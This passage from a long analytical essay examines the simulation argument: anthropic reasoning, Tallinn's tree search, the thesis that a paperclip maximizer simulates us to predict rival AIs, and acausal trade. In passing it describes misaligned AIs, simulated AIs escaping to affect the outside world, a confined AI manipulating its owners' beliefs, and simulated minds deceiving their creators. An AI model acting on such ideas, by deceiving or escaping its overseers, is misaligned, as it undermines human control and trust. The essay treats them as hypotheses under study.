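| 10 | 36.4% |
| 100 | 39.6% |
| 1,000 | 39.96% |
| 1,000,000 | 39.99996% |

If the janitor has a thousand copies and Trump has a million, their probabilities of being simulated differ by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. The janitor has only a 0.04% chance of being an original in a world full of simulations. Trump's chance is a thousand times smaller, but reducing a chance that is already so small barely changes the probability of being simulated. The same goes for an AI researcher whom simulators copy a thousand times as often as her neighbours.

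This calculation keeps the 40% fixed, and someone on Alexander's side could say that a person's own position should change it. Under SIA it does, because SIA weights each world in proportion to the number of copies of you in it. The janitor then reaches 99.75% and Trump reaches 99.99975%, so both are nearly certain that they are simulated, and the difference between them is still too small to matter.

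Under SSA, Trump and the janitor can reach different conclusions if everybody is in the reference class. Suppose there are 100 billion people in each history, a thousand simulated histories, and a million simulated Trumps in total. About one person in 100 million is then Trump, compared with one in 100 billion if there are no simulations. This gives Trump a Bayes factor of 1,000, which raises his credence that there are simulations from 40% to 99.85%. The janitor's credence doesn't change, because he makes up the same share of people in both worlds.

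But as Carlsmith points out, a civilisation that simulates so many Trumps presumably also contains enormous numbers of posthuman minds. If there are 10²⁰ of these minds and they belong in the reference class, Trump is a thousand times *rarer* in the world with simulations than in the world without them, and his probability of being simulated falls below 0.1%. The answer therefore changes from near certainty to near zero depending on whether posthuman minds count.

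Carlsmith suspects that the argument's psychological pull on some people goes well beyond its philosophical merits. It may amount to little more than a feeling that something odd must be going on, which people connect to simulations because their friends talk about them. He allows that a better version may exist and asks the argument's supporters to write it down.

### Simulations with only a few conscious people

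The table has one large jump near the top, between having no copies and having a few. If simulators never run full histories and simulate only key people, 100 times each, the AI researcher has a 39.6% chance of being simulated and the janitor has none. Personal involvement then matters a great deal, but the researcher's chance is no higher than it would be with 100 full histories. The two differ only because the janitor is no longer simulated.

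In his answer to the question "What if one is Elon Musk?", Bostrom suggests that a simulation might continuously compute only a few key individuals in enough detail to make them real observers. Everyone else might exist only while a key person was dealing with them, or the software might fake them from stored statistical patterns without producing any experience. Prominent people would then have a disproportionate share of human experience, which would give them a personal reason to suspect a simulation in addition to the general one.

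The forum post *Our Reality*, by Miller and co-authors, predicts that an AI would save resources in similar ways if it wanted to keep most of them for other purposes. The AI would fake most of the cosmos and most of human history, and many apparent people might have no experiences either.

This separates the researcher from the janitor only if full histories are extremely rare. Suppose the resources a simulation needs depend only on how many conscious people it contains. A simulation of 1,000 key people then needs one 8-millionth as much as a simulation of everyone alive. Simulators with enough resources for 100 full simulations might split them evenly between the two kinds, running 50 full simulations and 400 million small ones. The researcher then has 400 million copies and the janitor has 50, but the janitor's probability of being simulated is still 39.2%. Small simulations can therefore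 outnumber full ones by millions to one with almost no effect on his probability.

The argument also depends on a claim about consciousness. Bostrom's original paper, *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, supposes that simulated people are conscious if the simulation is detailed enough and a "quite widely accepted" view in the philosophy of mind is correct. Roughly, the view is that the right computation produces a mind whatever hardware it runs on. If this view is correct, an extra can lack experience only if a computation much simpler than a human brain's can produce its behaviour.

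Simulating someone in less than full detail seems easy enough for a stranger across the street. It is harder for a colleague who argues with the researcher every day and changes what she does. The head of an AI company reacts to staff, investors, officials and rivals, so a simulation that gets them wrong may also get the company wrong. If each of 1,000 key people needs 200 others simulated in full, and these groups don't overlap, about 200,000 people are conscious. The researcher's husband may then have as many copies as she does, even if he has never thought about AI.

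One reader of Alexander's argument asked whether it implies that most people are philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to conscious people but without any experience. It doesn't have to, because Bostrom's extras would run on a different computation from the key people, one that needs less computing power. Someone could therefore think zombies are impossible and still accept extras.

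The janitor can put his chance of being simulated at zero because he knows he is conscious and so can't be an unconscious extra. But an extra built to pass for a janitor would also claim to be conscious, so his claim isn't evidence for anyone else. If extras are conscious only while a key person is dealing with them, the janitor who cleans the researcher's office has 100 copies while she talks to him. He should then put his chance of being simulated at 39.6% during the conversation and at zero once he is back in the corridor. This follows from counting moments of experience, though it is hard to imagine anyone reasoning this way.

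A simulator trying to save computing power could also leave out the researcher. A commenter on *Our Reality* points out that engineers don't simulate cars or aircraft molecule by molecule, because large regularities let them reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude. An AI that needed only a rough prediction of what sort of AI humans would build might manage with simplified models that contain no conscious beings. The researcher's probability of being in such a simulation would then be zero, like the janitor's. Her work is evidence that she is simulated only if the simulation is detailed enough to make her conscious but crude enough to leave out the janitor. Nobody knows whether the useful simulation that takes the least computing power falls in that range.

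Someone who is unsure can divide the 40% between the two possibilities. If half goes to worlds with 100 simulations of full histories and half to worlds with 100 simulations of key people only, the researcher has a 39.6% chance of being simulated and the janitor has a 19.8% chance. If only a tenth goes to the second kind of world, the janitor's chance rises to 35.6% and the researcher's stays the same. Because the second kind of world requires so many conditions to hold, a gap of a few percentage points seems more reasonable than a factor of millions.

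### Who counts as close

Who would belong to the favoured group depends on what the simulators want to know. The post about the first 1,000 people assumes that they want to know the final AI's properties, so it leaves out researchers who merely make AI more capable, since their work affects those properties less. It includes many of its own readers, on the grounds that they could have some influence on what a superintelligence is like.

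Belonging to a much larger group is much weaker evidence. If, for illustration, a million people now work on AI in some relevant way, they are one in 8,000 living people, and the largest Bayes factor that membership could give any of them is 8,000. For the first 1,000 people, the limit was 8 million. Even more people only read about AI, so the limit for them is lower still.

Lermen also doubts that being close to AI gives people influence over it. An engineer at an AI company may spend the day approving code that an AI suggested, to raise a service's uptime from 99.2% to 99.3%. Lermen thinks the race to superintelligence leaves everyone with little freedom to act, and compares us to someone already going over a waterfall, who had more control fifteen minutes earlier. Whether the Second World War happened may have mattered more to how AI turns out than anything people do now. If that is right,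 simulators who rerun the most consequential thoughts would have little reason to simulate most of the people who now work at AI companies, and might prefer to simulate some generals and politicians of the 1930s.

Personal involvement can also be defined broadly enough to include being the parent of someone who may work on AI. One commenter on the post, whose young son had a talent for programming, reasoned that the theory made the boy more likely to end up working on AI. On this reasoning, AIs would run more simulations of the father if the son helped to create AI, so a father who finds himself existing should expect to have such a son. The conclusion follows from the premises, which shows that they allow a belief about simulators to support a forecast of a child's career without any information about the child beyond his talent.

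The heads of the leading AI companies are the clearest candidates for this extra evidence, but the advice to them conflicts. By Bostrom's answer, someone like Elon Musk has extra reason to suspect a simulation. *Our Reality* advises Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in a note to have "much less credence" in its thesis than other readers, and it gives the same advice to the leading AI models, if they are conscious.

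The two pieces of advice are about different hypotheses. Bostrom discusses whether a prominent person is simulated. *Our Reality* argues that an AI is simulating us for research, partly because we don't seem to be in a game. People who play historical video games usually choose to be kings rather than peasants, so if our world were entertainment, its conscious inhabitants would probably have exciting roles. Most readers don't, but Altman and Musk do, so they can't use this argument.

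The note still seems too strong. The same post suggests that its readers are interested in AI because a research simulation may consist largely of people with that interest. Such a simulation would almost certainly include Altman, the head of OpenAI. Suppose he thinks that, if he is simulated, the simulation is equally likely to be for research or entertainment. His position makes entertainment more likely only if games put people in roles like his more often than research simulations do. If both do so equally often, his position isn't evidence for either.

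Personal involvement may be much better evidence about the *kind* of simulation than about whether there is one. Suppose half of all simulated people in our period live in full histories, and half in simulations that contain only the 1,000 AI pioneers. A simulated pioneer is then about 8 million times more likely to be in the second kind, even if, as in the table, her chance of being simulated at all stays just below 40%. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had earlier suggested something similar about himself, saying that if he is being simulated, this is where most of his simulations would be. In the comments on *Our Reality*, someone asked why he didn't take the idea more seriously, given how strange it was that he was one of the few people so worried about AI. He replied that it was "a big pile of assumptions" and that he generally didn't much trust anthropic reasoning (reasoning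 from one's own existence and position).

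## Why searching for other superintelligences would produce many simulated pre-AI years

The date is evidence of a simulation only if simulators concentrate on our period, and so far nothing has explained why they would. Tallinn (2012), in the Singularity Summit talk *Why Now?*, gave an explanation that does not require them to find the period interesting. An efficient search for other superintelligences would, as a by-product, concentrate simulated lives just before the creation of a superintelligence.

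### Tallinn's puzzle

Tallinn told the story as a cartoon about a programmer called Fred. Fred sees a professor on television predict that computers will soon design better computers, and that this will continue until most of the matter in the universe is computing hardware. Fred's company develops new computers, so he may be one of the people who determine the outcome.

Tallinn says someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10⁶⁰ should assume they have misunderstood the rules. He thinks the era after superintelligence should last at least a trillion trillion times longer than the era before it, so Fred's place in history looks too lucky to accept at face value.

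Tallinn therefore looks for rules that would make Fred's position ordinary. Drivers often find themselves in the slow lane because most of the cars are there. Similarly, Fred's position would be a common one if something in the universe produced huge numbers of experiences like his.

Counting experiences gets difficult if the universe is infinite, because every kind of experience may then occur infinitely often. Tallinn answers that we lose lotteries more often than we win them, so frequency must still matter somehow. His point is fair, but it doesn't give us a method for counting experiences in an infinite universe.

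### The tree search

A superintelligence might want to communicate with others, but some may be so far away that their signals can never reach it, and travelling to look for them would waste a lot of energy. Tallinn suggests that it could compute them instead. If the universe is computable, meaning that a computer could in principle work out everything that happens in it, then a distant superintelligence is the result of a computation that another superintelligence could run locally. If two of them each interacted with an accurate simulation of the other, they might be unable to tell this from a real conversation.

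The superintelligence doesn't know which others exist, so it has to search through the possible ones. It simulates a civilisation until it builds a superintelligence, then simulates another, and keeps the superintelligences that seem most interesting or useful to talk to. Many of these histories have the same past, which an efficient program would compute only once.

If a history lasts five years, the program first runs all five and gets one superintelligence. It then returns to the start of year five, changes something small, and runs that year again. Next it returns to the start of year four and runs a new version of that year, followed by two new versions of year five. It continues until each version of a year has led to two versions of the next.

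| | 16 separate histories | Every history splits in two each year | One rerun from each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of year 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Versions of year 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Versions of year 3 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Versions of year 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Versions of year 5 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Total simulated years | 80 | 31 | 15 |
| Share that are final years | 20% | 52% | 33% |

The tree in the middle column produces as many superintelligences as the separate histories do, with less than half the computing. In a longer tree, almost exactly half of all simulated years are final years, a quarter are the year before, and the share keeps halving with each earlier year. About 1 in 2ᵏ simulated years are more than *k* years before the end, so about one in a thousand are more than ten years before it.

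The tree produces this concentration by leaving out repeats of the early years. It contains sixteen final years, as many as the separate histories do, so the number of people living just before superintelligence rises only if the simulator uses the saved computation to run more endings.

The last column follows an illustration from the talk, in which Tallinn asks the audience to imagine a film of a simulated universe. The program erases the last frame and renders it differently, then erases the last two frames, and so on. The numbers grow steadily if each restart produces only one new version, and exponentially only if the program also branches the new versions.

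### Are we too far from the end?

One early commenter on the talk objected that if the number of simulated people grows exponentially and the search is as efficient as possible, we should be a fraction of a second from the end, but we seem to be years or decades away.

Transformative AI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, so the people who heard Tallinn in 2012 were at least 14 years away from it. If the number of histories doubles every year, the chance of being that far away is 1 in 2¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000. If it doubles every month, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

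Versions of 2012 even make up a smaller share of the simulated years in the tree than they would in a much cruder simulation. Suppose the simulated history ends just after 2026. If the number of branches doubles every year, about one simulated year in 33,000 is a version of 2012, compared with one in a thousand if the simulator instead ran the last thousand years straight through each time.

The objection still applies under SIA. SIA ignores how many others live later, so a tree with a thousand versions of 2012 counts as much as a thousand separate histories. But with enough computing for a million simulated years, the doubling tree has room for only about 30 versions of 2012, while the straight runs contain a thousand, so SIA favours the straight runs by about 33 to 1.

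Cosmologists have met a similar problem in theories where space expands exponentially forever and new universes keep forming in it. One way of counting implies that most universes at any moment have only just formed, so nearly all observers should live much sooner after their own big bang than we do. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) puts the chance of living as late as we do at about 1 in e to the power of 10⁶⁰, and takes this as a reason to reject that way of counting. A listener in 2012 could reject a tree that doubles every month for a similar reason.

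But there may be another way to count. *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* uses a toy model in which the number of new universes doubles at each step. If we count everyone who has lived by a certain date, the typical observer lives in a very young universe. If we instead count everyone who ever lives in the universes that form before that date, observers are spread evenly over all ages. In the five-year tree, we could similarly choose one of the sixteen superintelligences at random and then a random year from its past. Each year would have a 20% chance, as it does with separate histories. This method would remove the objection, but also the concentration that Tallinn needs. SSA doesn't allow it anyway, because the people in year one live through that year only once, however many futures follow from it.

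### Choosing a slower rate

Slower branching is a better answer to the objection.

| Time for the number of histories to double | Chance of being at least 14 years from the end |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.006% |
| 2 years | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 14% |
| 10 years | 38% |
| 20 years | 62% |
| 100 years | 91% |

The growth rate that best fits someone exactly 14 years from the end is roughly 7% a year, which means doubling about every 9.7 years. At that rate, about 97% of simulated years fall in the last fifty, so the simulation is still heavily concentrated on the period before AI.

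However, we chose this rate after looking at the date. With a doubling every ten years, the chance of finding oneself in 2012 is about 2.5%, or 25 times the chance with straight runs. Suppose someone had no idea of the rate beforehand and thought doubling times of a day, a month, a year, a decade and a century equally likely. Averaged over all five, the chance is only about 0.6%, or about 6 times the chance with straight runs. Anyone who shared the commenter's view that an efficient search branches as fast as possible would have given nearly all the probability to the shortest doubling times, and the tree would then make 2012 less likely than straight runs do.

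The objection is weaker for someone reading in December 2026 who accepts the shortest forecasts. Even with yearly doubling, there is a one in four chance of being more than two years from the end. By the same reasoning, Tallinn's audience in 2012 would have wrongly concluded that they probably had about a year left. But if the tree is real, simulated people in 2012 are rare compared with those who come later, so their mistake does not refute the tree. The objection remains a problem for any tree that doubles every day or every second.

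A reason to expect slow branching that doesn't depend on the date would help most, and climate science suggests one. Researchers who study extreme weather often can't wait for it to turn up in a simulation. Instead, they use a method called ensemble boosting, in which they take an extreme event that a simulation has already produced, go back to shortly before it, make a tiny change, and run the model again. Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, used this method to produce plausible heatwaves hotter than the record-breaking 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

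Restarting a simulation just before the extreme event would be useless. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025) explain in *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* that the restart has to come early enough for the new runs to diverge, but not so early that the event disappears. In their simplified model of the atmosphere, the best restart point was about one to three eddy turnover times before the event.

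A superintelligence looking for a variety of other superintelligences would also have reason not to restart in the last second, because it would get the same AI again. To get a different one, it might have to go back far enough for another company to take the lead, or for researchers to settle on another way of training AI. That could easily mean going back years or decades. It has less reason than the climate scientists to worry about going back too far, since superintelligence may arrive in most histories, but longer reruns need more computing power.

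Restarts like these need not produce exponential growth. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses simulations of three heatwaves around Paris. For each heatwave, 100 reruns start on each of the twelve days from 15 to 4 days before the peak, so the number in progress climbs by 100 a day to 1,200 and then stays there. If a superintelligence did the same with years, restarting equally often from every year between 50 and 10 years before the end, more than half of the simulated years would lie more than 14 years before the end. Tallinn's audience would then have been at an ordinary point among the simulated years. The simulations would still cover only the last fifty years, but that limit would be the simulator's choice rather than a consequence of the tree.

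### Would a superintelligence search this way?

A full tree of histories soon becomes impossible to compute. If the number of histories doubles every year, 300 years of branching produces about 10⁹⁰ of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers who estimate the probability of rare failures by splitting simulations have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016), too much splitting makes the computing effort grow exponentially, while too little makes the estimates unreliable.

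The superintelligence could begin branching late, which would support Tallinn's argument, or it could drop unpromising histories as it goes. Finkel and O'Gorman describe climate programs that do this, stopping some runs early and making varied copies of others. If the program drops as many histories as it adds, the number in progress stays constant and every year has the same number of simulated people. The search would still be efficient, but nobody would have reason to expect to live near the end.

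The simulator also has to choose where the tree branches. History can fork at any time, not only when people decide whether to found a company or sign a treaty. A commenter on *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* points out that in a chaotic system like the atmosphere, even the slightest noise grows into large errors. A small change to the weather in 1326 would eventually change who met whom and who was born. If the character of a superintelligence depends mainly on what people do in the last few decades before it, the simulator should branch in those decades. If it depends mainly on the biology of the species that builds it, the simulator would do better to vary evolution, and most of the simulated lives might belong to animals.

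Tallinn defends the assumption of a computable universe by saying that nobody has yet found a physical process that a computer could not in principle model, and that a program can easily include quantum randomness. This may well be right, but simulating a computable universe could still require more computing power than the simulator has. The superintelligence at the end of a simulated history might control as much matter as the one simulating it, which then couldn't simulate it in full. The simulated superintelligence might also be running its own search for others. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) describes a hypothetical chain of species in which each simulates the one below it. If two superintelligences instead each ran a complete simulation of the other, each simulation would have to contain another, without end.

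The simulator therefore needs some shortcut for predicting the other superintelligence. If it has one, it is unclear why it would need to fully simulate the much simpler humans who came first. This seems a more serious difficulty than our distance from the end, because we could be in the simulation only if it fully simulated people.

Weather research already has a partial shortcut. The AI model in *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) can generate a thousand different 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same storm or heatwave. It generates each sequence all at once instead of stepping forward through time. Some of the sequences are physically unrealistic, and human history is harder to predict than three days of weather, but a superintelligence should have much better methods.

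Like Bostrom, Tallinn expects simulators to save computing power on whatever the people inside aren't looking at. In *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 Manifold interview, he put the chance that we are simulated at "50/50" and said that, if simulators care about resources, most of our copies should be in worlds simulated only crudely at the smallest scales. This would reduce the computing power needed to simulate people's surroundings, but not the people themselves.

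Even if the tree works as Tallinn describes, it explains only why someone who lives before superintelligence should expect to live shortly before it, not why we live before it at all. The simulator wants to talk to superintelligences, so it might devote nearly all its computing to them and very little to the people who built them. Our position would then still be surprising under SSA with all minds in the reference class. One reply is that a superintelligence's origins may be the best guide to what it is like, so simulators would have good reason to study those origins closely.

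Conversation may also be a weak motive. In the same interview, Tallinn said he now thinks we are alone in our Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe we can observe. If so, simulation is the only way for an AI from Earth to "meet" another, but Tallinn also thought that being alone would give such an AI less reason to take others into account. He calls the whole account a hypothesis, and says that even people who believe it should go on acting as if the world were physical. The tree would work just as well, though, for a superintelligence that only wanted to know what its possible rivals or trading partners were like.

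## Simulating other civilisations to predict their AIs

Tallinn's tree search doesn't explain why a superintelligence with some shortcut for predicting other superintelligences would simulate the people who built them. The central idea of *Our Reality*, which Miller and Turchin posted on LessWrong in April 2025, is that simulating the builders is the shortcut. They think a paperclip maximizer is probably simulating us to find out what kinds of superintelligence it will meet as it spreads through space.

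An AI could simulate rival AIs directly, but they might find a way to affect the world outside the simulation, and real AIs of the same kind might treat the simulation as a hostile act. Ending the simulation just before the simulated people finish building their AI would be safer and take less computation.

### The paperclip-maximizer thesis

The argument starts from the claim that evolved minds vary much less than possible AIs. Natural selection limits what kinds of species can invent computers, but such a species could build an AI with almost any goal. A simulator can therefore take a range of plausible species, run each one forward until it is about to create a superintelligence, and work out what that superintelligence would be like. The results would help it decide how many resources to put into defence. They might also let it avoid war or begin trading with AIs it has not yet met.

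The next premise is that humans are likely to build a paperclip maximizer. If we are a fairly typical technological species, others build them too, so there are many possible simulators. Whatever such an AI's goal, knowing about its rivals would help it, just as money helps people with very different ambitions. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. An AI with the resources of thousands of galaxies could do a great deal of research. The final premise is that we are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

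The first premise compares the variety of evolved minds with the variety of possible AIs, but it matters more how well a species' history predicts its AI. If tiny accidents during training determine an AI's goals, the simulator has to simulate the training too, many times over. If competition leads every species to build much the same AI, one or two histories would be enough. Simulating many species makes sense only if different histories lead to different AIs in a fairly regular way.

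The simulator is more likely to meet AIs that started expanding early. An AI that has been expanding for twice as long has spread through about eight times the volume, if it travels at a constant speed and we ignore the expansion of the universe. Miller and Turchin therefore think the simulator would run more simulations of civilisations that arose early in the universe's history, as ours seems to have done.

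### How many histories it would run

Suppose the simulator wants to know what fraction of technological species build an AI that would attack it. Estimating this to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 10,000 simulated histories. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes at most about a million. Each extra digit of accuracy needs a hundred times as many histories, so at some point the simulator would do better to spend the resources on something else.

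Even 10,000 histories could make it likely that we are simulated. If one civilisation in a thousand produces an AI that runs that many, there are ten simulated civilisations for every real one. The simulator would probably want more histories than that, since it also needs to know how strong its rivals are, what they want and whether they keep agreements.

The simulator would run some histories more often than others. A commenter on *Our Reality* compares the problem to testing a poker program. The tester could deal 100,000 starting hands and play each 100 times, but the program always folds many of them, so replaying those reveals nothing. The tester therefore picks the 10,000 hands with the most variable results, plays each 1,000 times, and then does the same with the next cards. A simulator could similarly skip histories whose outcome is already clear and rerun those that could go either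 way.

The standard statistical rule for groups of equal size is to sample each in proportion to how much its results vary. If one species builds a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers') 99% of the time and another does so half the time, the second should get about five times as many runs. Miller and Turchin conclude instead that the simulator would mostly study reckless species, because misaligned AIs are so varied that a representative sample of them has to be large. Which species the simulator should study more therefore depends on whether it wants to know how often AIs are aligned or what misaligned AIs want.

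This argument assumes that the AI might meet a rival. Miller and Turchin accept that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that it almost certainly never will. But even a small chance could justify a lot of research. Suppose an AI controls 1,000 galaxies and has a 1% chance of ever meeting a rival, and that knowing what the rival was like would then save it 1% of its resources. The knowledge is worth a tenth of a galaxy. If the chance of a meeting is only one in a trillion, the knowledge is still worth about one star, which could power a great many simulations.

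That is the value of the whole answer, though, and simulations are worth only what they add to the simulator's existing knowledge. If the simulator could work out nearly everything by thinking alone, simulations might not be worth even a small part of that star.

### Trading with AIs it will never meet

An AI that expects no visitors might still want to know about other civilisations so that it can trade with them acausally. In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other does. Suppose we value happy animals and a distant civilisation values beautiful paperclips. We could make some paperclips because we predict that they will look after some animals if and only if we make the paperclips. Neither side can check what the other does, so each needs to predict accurately what the other wants and whether it would keep the deal.

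Tom Davidson, in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, says that our world is exactly what a trader would simulate, because our civilisation will soon be able to lock in such deals. A simulation would reveal who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. He adds that the simulation's purpose hardly matters, because someone who simulated Earth for entertainment would still sell this information to neighbours who wanted it for trade.

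This argument is about how simulators would use the results. Trading them could even reduce the number of simulations because, as Davidson says, traders who can buy information about Earth will run fewer simulations of it themselves. The information may also be worth less than he suggests. One reply is that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. Another is that an entertainer might rerun an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, which would make the results a poor guide to what usually happens.

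A more basic objection in the same discussion is that nobody has a formal theory of rational decision good enough to show that acausal trade makes sense. Davidson answers that several of the leading theories seem to allow it, and that it is enough for some powerful agents to follow one of them. In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. The claim about imperfect simulations seems too strong, since people often make agreements based on imperfect predictions about each other. The worry that a trader could never find out that its prediction was wrong is harder to dismiss.

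The sceptic also told Davidson that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders could only sample a few and respond to the average, so each civilisation would be tempted to benefit without contributing. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each will be simulated a million times on average. Traders could then reward only the civilisations that they see rewarding others. But the average is a million only if every simulation matches a real civilisation. There are vastly more possible histories than real ones, so most simulated civilisations may have no real counterpart to trade with, and most real ones may never be simulated.

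### Aligned AIs, philosophy and history

The simulator may particularly want to know how often species manage to build an AI that shares their values. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin suggest that an AI protecting its biological makers might judge other AIs by how they had treated civilisations like ours. An AI would therefore benefit from knowing how common such protectors are. Learning how often species succeed is the purpose that best fits our own position, because success depends on what people do in the years just before they build a superintelligence.

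An aligned AI could have the same reason to run these simulations as a paperclip maximizer. A commenter on *Our Reality* points out that it could be expanding too, and would want an accurate picture of its neighbours just as much. It might object to making people suffer for research, but another commenter thinks it could fake most of the suffering and still get useful results.

A third commenter suggests the simulators are trying to solve philosophy. They might worry that their own approach is mistaken but too attractive to abandon, and want to see where other traditions lead when left alone. Western philosophy has already split into analytic and continental schools that struggle to appreciate each other's work. When someone asked why the simulators don't help us, the commenter replied that perhaps they usually do, and that the civilisations they help soon reach dead ends.

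In the discussion under Grace's post about simulations, someone asked why the simulators wouldn't just simulate a philosopher. The answer was that philosophical progress may need a whole civilisation, and that a philosopher who knew why he had been created might try to deceive his creators. This answer would explain why a simulation contained real thinkers. It also gives the simulators a reason to end the simulation before we build a superintelligence, which could deceive them more easily, but no strong reason to simulate the 2020s rather than ancient Athens.

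Historical curiosity is the most familiar motive. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) also mentions sociological research, strategic planning and "exotic tourism", in which the simulators visit other eras themselves, but adds that a society like ours might think it wrong to create conscious people and deceive them. An AI's origins would be an obvious subject for historians. But a single reconstruction of our period would contain only as many people as the original, so historians would have to rerun it often for simulated people to greatly outnumber the originals. They might do so to see what would have happened if some event had gone differently.

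Lermen doubts that a superintelligence would care, comparing it to a rich person who could arrange thousands of stones into prime-numbered piles but has no reason to. Someone replied that we would be very interested in simulating how life began, even though the first living things were far simpler than we are. This is a fair reason to think a superintelligence might be curious about simpler beings, but it doesn't show that historical research would need more than a handful of simulations.

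### Aliens or descendants

*Our Reality* shares an author with a paper from six years earlier, *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019), which argues that we are more likely to be in an alien simulation than in one our descendants run. The earlier paper replaces Bostrom's three alternatives with two: either we are simulated, or hardly anything in the whole universe creates simulations. Human extinction is no longer an alternative to our being simulated, because other civilisations could simulate us even if we never simulate anyone. A decision by our descendants not to run simulations isn't an alternative either, since every other civilisation would have to abstain too.

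Aliens who see no other civilisations will wonder why, a question known as the Fermi paradox. To find out, they could simulate many possible civilisations and see how often these destroy themselves or build dangerous AIs. Turchin and colleagues call this a Fermi simulation, and think it could reasonably cover about 150 years, from the early 20th century to the arrival of superintelligence.

If we are simulated but can't tell which simulated civilisation we are, the chance that aliens are simulating us depends on whether each superintelligence runs more simulations of other civilisations than of its own past. The number of possible alien simulators matters less, because every alien civilisation also has a past of its own to simulate. Suppose there are a billion superintelligences, and each runs 1,000 simulations of its own past and 10,000 of other possible civilisations. Aliens would then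 be simulating ten elevenths of all simulated civilisations. The proportion would be the same with a hundred superintelligences or a trillion.

Turchin and colleagues estimate roughly how many simulations each purpose would need.

| Purpose | Rough number of simulations |
|---|---|
| Confining a new AI in a virtual world to test it | Tens to thousands |
| Letting a confined AI make its owners unsure whether they are real | Tens to thousands |
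| Working out what humans value | A few |
| Exploring how the arrival of superintelligence can turn out | Perhaps trillions |
| Producing training data for new AIs | Probably not very many |
| Solving the Fermi paradox | Many, with no figure given |
| Bringing back the dead | Possibly one |

They also consider entertainment a likely purpose for simulations, since most of the simulations people create today are films, books and games, though they think most human lives are too boring to make a good game. They conclude that we are probably in a simulation that uses few resources, made for science or entertainment, of a possible history close in time to the first superintelligence. They allow that we might instead be in one designed to contain as many observers as possible, perhaps to resurrect people.

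The figure of trillions comes from a plan to make every possible hostile AI wonder whether it is being simulated, so that it hesitates to harm humans. Predicting what other AIs are like would take far fewer simulations if the earlier sampling calculation is about right, but Turchin and colleagues don't give a separate number for it. The table is useful for comparing the purposes, but its largest entry doesn't show that prediction alone would produce trillions of simulations.

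### How much of existence such simulations make up

The most specific estimates are in a comment under Grace's post. They use the idea of *measure*, the weight we give to observers when we work out which of them we are likely to be. In a finite world where every mind counts equally, an observer's measure is its share of all minds. In an infinite universe, simple counting doesn't work, so we need another way to weight observers.

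Copies cause another difficulty. If a computer ran a mind on thick enough circuits, someone could slice them lengthwise and get two computers, each running the same mind. It seems odd that a cut could double the number of minds. Turchin and colleagues suggest avoiding this by making a mind's measure proportional to the energy its computation uses. A simulated person who needs a millionth of a brain's energy would then count for a millionth as much as a real one. But if there were a billion simulated people for each real person, the simulated people would still have a thousand times as much measure in total.

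The commenter thinks that simulations for science and acausal trade have more than 1/100,000 of all measure, perhaps half of it in simulations that roughly match our situation. Ancestor simulations of our period might have less than a trillionth. They call the first figure "very unconfident" and warn of "massive model uncertainty", meaning that the whole framework behind the numbers could be wrong.

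Real people in our situation may have less than 1/100,000 of all measure. Suppose measure is a head count and 10¹⁵ people are still to come, as in the earlier example. The 8 billion people alive today then have about 8 millionths of it. Half of 1/100,000 is 5 millionths, so the chance that we are in a science or trade simulation would be 5/(5 + 8), or about 38%. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, simulated people in our situation would be more than 600 million times as common as real ones on the same estimate. Even if ancestor simulations had a trillionth of all measure, the people in them would outnumber the real people by 125 to 1.

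The estimates also seem to make science and trade simulations ten million times as likely as ancestor simulations. The commenter rejects this, arguing that model uncertainty brings the probabilities much closer together. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that ancestor simulations have a trillionth of all measure and a 10% chance that they have a millionth. Their expected share is then about one ten-millionth, which makes science and trade simulations only 100 times as likely. None of these figures is based on data, so they are best read as one careful person's guess about which kind of simulation is more common.

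### Whether reasoning could replace simulation

A superintelligence might be able to predict others without simulating anybody. *Our Reality* lists this as the first reason its thesis might be false, since the logic of competition may make all superintelligences predictable to each other. One commenter compares simulating humans to understand a superintelligence to studying the single-celled organisms humans evolved from to understand human psychology. The commenter thinks an AI preparing for war with an unknown opponent would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory.

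If AIs converge on the same ways of reasoning and fighting, that could be enough to settle how many resources to put into defence without simulating them, but it wouldn't reveal their goals. A trader would need to know those goals, since two AIs might use identical strategies to fill their galaxies with entirely different things. Convergence is therefore a better objection to simulating AIs for defence than for trade.

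*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), for example, infers what old AIs are like from general principles. It assumes that very old societies or AIs probably exist, and that their morals have evolved too. They don't seem to settle every available place or build civilisations that use the energy of a whole galaxy, so perhaps they have good reasons not to. If that is right, the expanding rivals in *Our Reality* are rare, and a paperclip maximizer has less need to study them. But the lack of visible expansion could also mean that no old AIs exist. Such uncertainty might lead a superintelligence to run simulations.

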